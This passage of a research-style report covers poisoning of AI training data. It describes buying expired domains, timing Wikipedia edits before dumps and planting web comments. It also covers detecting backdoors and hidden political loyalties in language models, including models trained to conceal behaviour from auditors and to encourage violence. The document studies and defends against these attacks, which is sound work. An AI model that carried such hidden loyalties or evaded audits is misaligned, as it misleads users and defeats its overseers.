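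With the same exposure, common and concrete facts moved further towards the false answer than specialised ones did, although obscure subjects were expected to be easier to shift. A lack of coverage may therefore not make a model's existing answer easier to change. The attacker's advantage on an obscure subject would instead come from needing fewer documents to outnumber the rest. This experiment could not show that advantage because it gave every fact the same amount of new text.

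Political opinions also differ from facts of this kind. Almost every page that mentions the capital of France names Paris, whereas a corpus already contains arguments for and against most policies. A planted article that favours one side of a familiar dispute resembles many others in the corpus, so it teaches the model little that is new. On a subject that few people have written about, a planted article might contain the only argument in the corpus.

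Whole languages can be thinly covered in this sense. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language that has little text online, which puts developers of non-English models at particular risk. But the attacker also gains less, since fewer people ask chatbots about a town council race or write to them in Uyghur. A chatbot that searches the web may also answer an obscure question mainly from the pages it retrieves, and those pages would then matter more than anything planted in its training data.

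## Can an outsider plant text through expired domains or timed Wikipedia edits?

For years, most researchers who studied poisoning assumed that an attacker could get text into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, final version 2024). In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys lapsed web domains that a dataset still lists. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy. They write that both attacks guarantee inclusion in the dataset, but they also estimate that a timed Wikipedia edit is far from certain to be included.

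### Datasets that list addresses

Collections of billions of images are hard to share because of their size, copyright and privacy. The images in LAION-5B, for example, would fill several hundred terabytes. Its maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original sites. Those sites can change after the list is published. If a domain's owner stops paying, the registration expires, and anyone can buy the domain and put something else at the listed addresses. People who download the dataset later then get different images from those the maintainers saw, which is why this attack is called "split-view" poisoning.

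Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two locations, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it. They left out domains that speculators already held. For $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61% across the ten datasets. The table shows five of these datasets, with image counts in the last column calculated from the percentages.

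| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 107,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 650 |

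The main text of the final version gives 0.02% to 0.79% for $1,000, but those figures seem to be left over from the first version, in which Carlini and colleagues used a budget of $10,000.

Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total to buy. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire.

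Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the team bought six such domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for those images. More than 800 downloads in six months met this test, and an attacker could have poisoned any of them. The team returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned none.

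The researchers also tested how much damage such an attack could do by training an image model on an altered copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing only images on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. In one test, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 60% of the target images. In another, a filter for explicit pictures wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless images they targeted. Each test had only ten targets, but as in later findings on language models, a small absolute number of examples was enough.

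The team found no sign of such an attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly by August 2022. None of the few thousand domains the team sampled there looked malicious, but a sample from 2022 can't rule out a small attack or a later one.

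### From image lists to text

All ten datasets were image datasets. The final version of the paper adds three from 2023, including Falcon RefinedWeb, which is best known as training text for a language model. But RefinedWeb's text is distributed as finished files, so the share an attacker could control by buying expired domains presumably refers to the image URLs that accompany the text.

Text takes up far less space than images, so most text corpora come as finished files. Anyone who downloads an old Common Crawl release gets each page as it was when the crawler visited, and buying one of those domains afterwards doesn't change the file. Split-view poisoning in the strict sense doesn't work on such corpora, and the $60 figure doesn't apply to them. A text dataset that contained only web addresses would have the same weakness as LAION.

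The next crawl is still open to attack, though. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues describe a variant aimed at Common Crawl. The crawler returns to domains it already knows, so someone who buys an expired one can get text into every new release for as long as they keep the domain. No moderator reviews the pages. The new owner can also add links that lead the crawler to other pages and sites, so the team concludes that an attacker could inject any number of pages. Searching ten years of Common Crawl's public index for domains cost them 84 cents.

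The team did not try the attack on Common Crawl, and it is less certain to work than the one on image lists. A buyer of a listed image address knows that every later download will include it, but nobody outside Common Crawl knows which pages the crawler will take. The crawler also seems to give lower priority to domains that have failed to respond several times in a row. It visited the team's own domains relatively little, although this may be because the team deliberately set them to return errors.

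An outsider does not need an expired domain. One crawl released in autumn 2022 held 3.15 billion pages from 34 million domains, and 1.3 billion of the page addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. A new website can also get in, and someone who posts comments on other people's pages needs no domain. An old domain has a history with the crawler and existing links from other sites, which probably make its pages more likely to be included.

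A change in a domain's ownership also affects only later releases. The Olmo 3 team drew on 104 releases. If someone had taken over a site a month before the last one, the planted pages would have appeared only in that release, and all the earlier ones would still have contained the site's original pages.

Carlini and colleagues consider Common Crawl as a whole too large to poison in practice, but they point out that filtering can concentrate the poison. One megabyte of planted text, or very roughly 150 documents of the length used in the gibberish experiment, would be about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl release. If the text survived the selection process for CC-100, a multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl, it would be about 12 millionths of the English part or 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

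This route appears as open in 2026 as it was in 2023, although a planted page still has to pass the developer's filters.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a copy

Wikipedia has long been a standard source of training data. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model, and 1.5% of the Pile dataset. Anyone can edit it, but other editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a crude edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set.

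Carlini and colleagues noticed that dataset builders usually take Wikipedia's text from dumps, which are regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. Wikipedia offers these instead of allowing crawling. If a false sentence is on a page when the page is copied, it stays in that dump even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later.

The program copied each article at a fairly predictable time. In 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, starting at a published time. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and their pace changed little from one copy to the next. The team could therefore estimate when the next copy would reach an article from when the last one did. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. There was roughly another half-hour of uncertainty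 because Wikimedia doesn't publish exactly when it copies each article, so the team had to infer the time from which edits were in the copy.

They then needed to know how long bad edits survive. Making bad edits to test this would have been unethical, so they collected every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the words editors typically use in their comments. They assumed each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the reverted edits had lasted less than five minutes, but 32% had lasted more than an hour.

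The estimate combines the two measurements:

share of edits that reach the copy = average over all articles of B × (1 − R)

B is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if it comes too late, and R is the probability that someone has reverted the edit by the time of the copy. An early edit gives editors more time to notice it, and a late one may miss the copy. The team tried a range of timings, and the best gave 6.5%. This is far below 32%, partly because the copying times were uncertain and the team cautiously used the earliest plausible time to decide whether an edit was too late and the latest to calculate the risk of reversion.

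### What the 6.5% assumes

The 6.5% figure is the average chance that a single timed edit succeeds, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia's articles that an attacker could poison. To poison that share, an attacker would have to edit every article once. The English edition has 7.6 million articles, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, so this would take nearly 90 edits a second for a whole day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably stop an attacker well short of 6.5%. Even poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits at this success rate, enough to attract attention.

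The team chose the best timing with hindsight, which makes the estimate slightly too high. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. They also assumed that malicious edits would last as long as reverted edits usually do, although a sudden wave of similar edits might alert editors.

The survival times cover only edits that someone eventually undid. A slanted sentence with a respectable citation might stay on the page for years and enter every copy made in that time, however the edit was timed. Frontrunning is mainly useful for falsehoods that editors would soon remove, so a patient propagandist may have little need for it.

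Timed Wikipedia editing is also poorly suited to shifting a model's opinion of a major party. The planted brand preferences took thousands of short texts about the same companies, and Wikipedia has a limited number of articles on any one subject. A single false claim about a little-known person is a more realistic aim. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues give the example of someone asking a database which politicians were gang members. DBpedia, a large public database, automatically extracts facts from copies of Wikipedia, so one small edit could add an innocent person to the list. Such databases may update even less often than new copies of Wikipedia are released, so the false entry could last for months.

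Smaller language editions are often more exposed. The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy, and the copying speed varies less, so the predictions are more accurate. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. The caveats about mass editing still apply, and the team doesn't expect anyone to reach such rates.

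### Defences and who adopted them

For address lists, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the maintainer publish a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. The downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

Checking downloaded images against their original hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Many of the rest had probably only been resized or saved in another format. In FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, a face-recognition model could still identify 88.2% of the altered images correctly. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more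 images, but an attacker can design a harmful image to match one.

After the team contacted them, maintainers added hashes to six of the ten datasets: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and two Conceptual Captions datasets. The team also added a check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, which users who want more images can leave off. The three datasets from 2023 had no hashes, even though they came out after the first version of the paper.

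The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in security methods. The team replied that those protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Two small, old datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, did have hashes, but almost none of the programs people used to download them checked the hashes. The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's novelty, but it doesn't reduce the risk of training on a poisoned download.

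Hashes can't protect a new crawl of the web, because pages often change for good reasons and there is no trusted original to compare them with. For Common Crawl, the team could suggest only that developers trust content that appears on many websites. With political text, this could exclude original reporting and admit a false story that a propaganda network had copied across hundreds of sites.

For Wikipedia they proposed two changes to the copying process:

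- Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an attacker who didn't know when the copy would reach an article would usually miss it. The team estimates that this would protect 89.5% of articles.
- Wikimedia could hold each copy back for a day or so and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. About half of all reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism to about a fifth.

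Neither would catch a subtle edit that looks legitimate to editors. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### How Wikipedia releases its text in 2026

Wikimedia changed its releases in January 2026, but apparently not because of poisoning. Its staff replaced the twice-monthly schedule with a monthly one and began to publish a new set of files alongside the old ones. They recorded the decision in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's public task tracker. In the ticket, they say they prefer the new files because these are more stable, and they don't mention a random order or a delay for corrections. On its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, the foundation now recommends the new files and labels the old ones as deprecated.

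Monthly copies give an attacker 12 opportunities a year instead of 24. Another ticket, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, describes new software that writes the files from a stored table of revisions, whereas the old programs fetched articles one after another. If the table has a single cutoff for all articles, an attacker would no longer need to predict when the copy reaches each one. That would make frontrunning easier, unless Wikimedia waits for late corrections before writing the files. No one seems to have published an estimate like the 6.5% for the new system.

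In February 2026, the ticket *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* listed duplicate rows in the stored table and problems with the accuracy of reconciliation, the process meant to keep the table consistent with the live wikis. One commenter asked whether the table was missing page deletions. If it was, a hoax article could have remained in the new files after editors deleted it from Wikipedia.

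The old system is still running. Bot operators complained that the new files had no equivalent of "pages-articles", a single file with the current text of all articles, and a staff member replied on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles". It is probably the most convenient file for building a training set. If the old programs still process the articles in order, the original attack may still work on this file, though only once a month.

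Most dataset builders have little protection against such an edit. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, reports that Wikipedia is in nearly every open training corpus, and that most builders download a dump and reduce it to plain text. This removes the record of who last changed an article and when, so a developer can't tell whether a sentence was added ten minutes or ten years before the dump. Others may then reuse the same text. *Wikipedia Monthly*, a public dataset by a developer known as omarkamali, converts each month's dump into text for language models. The January 2026 release has 56.3 million articles in 342 languages, including many from small Wikipedias with few people to catch a bad edit.

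Developers have better options than they had in 2023. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies each article with a machine-learning estimate of the risk that editors will revert its latest version, and its free dataset of English and French articles from May 2026 includes these estimates. A developer who left out recent high-risk revisions would get some of the benefit of a delayed copy without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce one. Wikimedia Enterprise also offers a live feed of every change, so a subscriber would receive the correction as well as the bad edit. In 2025, it reported that some organisations were replacing their own crawlers with its data.

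## How much planted text gets past filtering, and can the rest be found?

Posting a comment under someone else's article takes neither an expired domain nor a well-timed edit. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. Their method, HalfLife, follows planted text from the web page to the finished corpus and multiplies three probabilities:

inclusion probability = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

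With their measurements, this is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

### From a comment to the corpus

To get the 3.4%, the team searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release for signs of a comment section. In saved copies of pages, they then replaced real comments with short planted questions and answers. A standard program turned each page into plain text, discarding menus and other clutter, and the planted comment was still there 71.9% of the time. The pages then went through the filters the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3.

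| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality threshold for its topic | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Their introduction gives 0.15%, slightly more than the three probabilities produce. But the comparison assumes that an attacker comments on every crawled page with a comment section, which would be about 73 million pages (3.4%) in the October 2026 release. The two percentages also have different bases, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of what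 remained after filters removed most pages.

For a single comment that someone has managed to post, the first factor drops out, and the chance of inclusion is about 4%.

However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, the team found that only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the inclusion probability to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. An attacker who registered accounts could reach more pages.

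The team tested commenting on private copies of WordPress rather than on real websites, where posting could have harmed users. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, and its default settings accepted automated comments without an account. Real sites may have spam filters or moderators that a saved page doesn't show, so the true figure is probably lower. The estimate also covers only pages the crawler had already collected, and doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears. All the filtering figures come from one pipeline, and commercial developers may run their own crawlers with stricter or looser filters.

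The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a gap Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not clearly improve. The filters score whole pages, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages.

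### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Planting text through advertisements on other people's sites fails at the extraction step. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. About 5.6% contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than text written by advertisers. The test excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves individually.

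Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues used. They planted each kind in at least 250 pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Rewritten pages that still contained it |
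|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or thing is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps a passage's meaning but drops meaningless text. In the third row, the harmful answer survived in 70% of pages, but without its trigger, it no longer trains a backdoor into the model. Rewriting therefore works well against documents like those in the 250-document experiment but poorly against propaganda. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09% for a planted claim and to less than 0.002% for gibberish.

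### What a filter can catch

Deduplication works against someone who publishes one article on hundreds of sites. It is much less effective against repeated comments, because two different articles with the same comment underneath are still different documents. Graf and colleagues found that adding a deduplication step made no difference to the survival rates of planted text.

Quality filters remove a lot of text, but they score a page by how closely it resembles good writing, so a fluent, well-organised article containing a false claim can score as well as a true one.

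Filtering by source is more promising for political text. A developer can block known propaganda sites, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues suggest the latter, and also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. But a source filter covers only sources someone has already judged. New websites have no record, and blocking them all would exclude much honest writing.

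Comment-aware extraction would treat comments separately from the article, either dropping them or applying stricter filters. Dropping them would largely block the route that HalfLife measures, but it would also remove useful discussion from the training data and would not stop attackers from publishing text on their own sites. Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. Since WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, a change to its default settings could affect many of them at once.

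Developers can also search for the poison itself, with mixed results so far. Those results come from fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than a pretraining corpus. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Three programs for spotting unusual text and a language model acting as a quality judge were each set to flag the most suspicious 2%. Most configurations caught none of the poison, which looked like normal mathematics exercises. Yan and colleagues had more success with a quality judge, but some of their poisoned answers were visibly poor.

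In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour a particular politician, and checked whether an AI monitor could find the poisoned examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning each conversation was in a random sample of 100 from each training set. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave seven conversations the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. At 3.1%, it gave three the top rating, and one was poisoned. Samples of that size should have held about 12 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Lamerton and Roger note that even one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. However, the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which is much easier to notice than a mildly slanted article.

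### Why the filter has to be so good

If a fixed number of documents is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose an attack needs n documents in the final corpus and the filter catches a share r of the poison. The attacker then has to get

n / (1 − r)

documents as far as the filter. For n = 250, that is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, 25,000 if it catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Under the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the corpus, which means millions of documents for Olmo 3, a filter that let 250 through would have done its job perfectly well.

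The amount of poison a filter misses matters more than the number of false alarms it raises. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in 15 million. A filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag nearly 4 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 15,600 would be poison. No team could check all of those by hand, but a developer could delete them and lose only a thousandth of the corpus. Deleting them would be a bigger problem if the false alarms were concentrated in one language or on one subject. Nobody has measured how much poisoned political text a filter would miss in a pretraining corpus.

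An imperfect filter helps more against belief manipulation. Shifting a model's view of a well-covered subject probably takes thousands of documents or far more, and a filter that catches 90% of them forces an attacker to plant ten times as many.

### Who has the advantage?

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can inspect both the dataset and the trained model afterwards with whatever tools exist by then. Souly and colleagues justify publishing their results on the same grounds, arguing that publicity helps developers because they can still respond. They also call for defences that work when the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the corpus grows.

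Developers have some advantages over an outside attacker. The attacker gets no feedback on whether a page entered the corpus, and usually can't change the developer's copy. The developer can search an old corpus again when a new kind of attack becomes known. For an attack to succeed, extraction, filtering and post-training must all fail to stop it.

But moving second doesn't help a developer much if they don't know what to look for. The attacker picks one subject and one claim, while the developer has to consider all of them, in billions of documents. Attackers can also easily try again. If the developer discovers the poison only after training, they may have to train the model again. How much the developer gains by moving second therefore depends on how well the available tests work, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about tests on finished models.

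### Searching a model for triggers

The largest organised effort on hidden backdoors, or "Trojans", was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began in 2019. It covered image, language and other models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from possible bad behaviour to the input that would cause it. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computation. The report calls large language models an unsolved challenge, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea instead of a string. It also found that models pick up exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, so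 a tester who finds a trigger can't be sure that anyone planted it.

Later work seems better at finding simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Models tend to memorise the training examples that created a backdoor, so when the scanner prompts a model with only the special markers that begin a chat, the model often reproduces pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests recurring phrases as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. An approximate version often works too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact string.

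AI News (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot, though the developer could. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it may work less well on a backdoor that produces hostile answers about a politician, because those answers can vary widely.

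A backdoor is also harder to find when its trigger is a subject instead of a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then had the model generate 512 texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested whether unprompted output exposes a backdoor, not Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor tied to a party or a political topic could easily escape detection.

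Weight analysis has also had some success on small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. When the attacker designed the training to evade the test, the analysis recovered no part of the trigger in any of 16 cases. This evasion requires control of the training process, which someone who only publishes web pages doesn't have. But these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and one learned in pretraining may change the weights differently.

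People without the model's files can only look for a backdoor by prompting it, which is slow. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares two ways to do this on six models with backdoors. Feeding each answer back as the next prompt triggered the backdoor in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. On one model, neither method found anything.

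### Searching for a hidden political loyalty

Some tests come closer to political poisoning. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russian interests in policy analysis. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

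With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the model's internals were less effective. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations.

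This result may not carry over to an outsider's poison, even though that would also consist of documents. The team used 40,000 documents that described the hidden behaviour of a fictional assistant, which gave the model a description of itself to leak. Articles praising a party contain no such description. There is also some doubt about the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 of the smaller, 14-billion-parameter versions, in which only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Investigators may therefore have missed some behaviours because the models seldom showed them.

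Lamerton and Roger obtained much lower detection rates for their politician. Their models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, behaved normally unless a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician. In those conversations, the models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. Five kinds of fixed test, including direct questions, never exposed the loyalty when the tester didn't know the politician's name, even if the tester knew which kind of conversation triggered it. When the tester knew the name, success rates on these models ranged from 0% to 17%. Each test had only 30 answers per model, so a test with a true success rate of nearly 10% could still score zero.

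The loyalty was also hard to plant, requiring a training set of about 60,000 conversations, including many in which the model refused. In the same set-up, a backdoor that made the model respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed declaration of love for the politician worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Subtle behaviour is harder to find, but an attacker may have to supply far more text to produce it, which gives data filters more to catch.

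### Removing a backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a treated model was clean. Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and AI News concludes that the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

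Earlier experiments on post-training showed that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes another case, an attack on AI agents called BadAgent, in which the backdoor usually still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. However, BadAgent's main experiments poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, far more than an outsider could. The same review reports that training a model on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

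More targeted removal may be possible. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the change of language, but these were not always the features that best detected the trigger, so a developer can't rely on detection alone to choose which ones to switch off. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, while a developer facing a real attack would first have to find it.

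### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A general political slant appears in ordinary answers without a trigger, so a tester can see it. The tester may not be able to tell whether it came from an attacker, the normal mix of web text or post-training. A developer can try to reduce the slant without knowing its source.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured whether models treat opposing subjects equally. They used 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms, and asked the model to argue for and against both subjects in each pair. One score, sentiment consistency, compares the tone and framing of the paired answers. The other, helpfulness consistency, measures whether the model answers each request substantively. With both scores, a model can't pass by hedging on everything or by enthusiastically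 agreeing with whatever the user wants.

They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half of these rewarded helpful answers. For the other half, the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

where balance is highest for an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on the same topic. Because the two are multiplied, a perfectly balanced refusal earns nothing.

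| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model outscored every commercial model in the comparison, though developers have since released newer ones. It also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of even-handedness that Anthropic researchers wrote, so it had learned more than the style of its training prompts.

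Nobody appears to have tried this on a poisoned model. It would probably help against a planted slant on the subjects it covers, but it is less useful for detecting poison. Qwen3-14B scored only 20.9% on sentiment consistency to begin with, and a few points of planted bias would be hard to distinguish from that much existing bias.

The method also defines balance by sample answers that another language model wrote. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if those samples lean one way, the trained model will too. Their topics come from US and Western politics, and all the tests are single questions, not long conversations. A developer could add pairs for other countries, but only for disputes that someone has already thought of.

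## Has political propaganda already entered training data?

State propaganda has been in public training datasets for years, and commercial models can recite some of it. Pages from newer campaigns that seem to target chatbots have also turned up in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that a model learned from them.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The best-known of these campaigns is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pages. The Finnish group CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that Wikipedia articles, user notes on X and popular chatbots cited the network's sites as sources.

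DFRLab followed this in April 2026 with *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had been growing since 2023, so part of the jump came from the crawler, which started saving the site's pages much faster in November 2024. The network also makes crawling easier by publishing a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages. It runs its own sites, so it doesn't need the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues checked for signs of misuse.

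Forty thousand pages are very few in an archive that adds about 2 billion a month, and they would still have to pass a developer's filters. If they passed at the average rate for web documents in Olmo 3, about one in eighty, some 500 would remain. Blocking the network's sites by name would remove nearly all of them.

Official state media is far more common. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counts 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages in the unfiltered archive, although the FineWeb count includes many duplicates. State outlets of every kind, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025. But government-controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much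 of the recent rise happened because independent outlets began to block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking may shift training data towards low-quality or polarised text.

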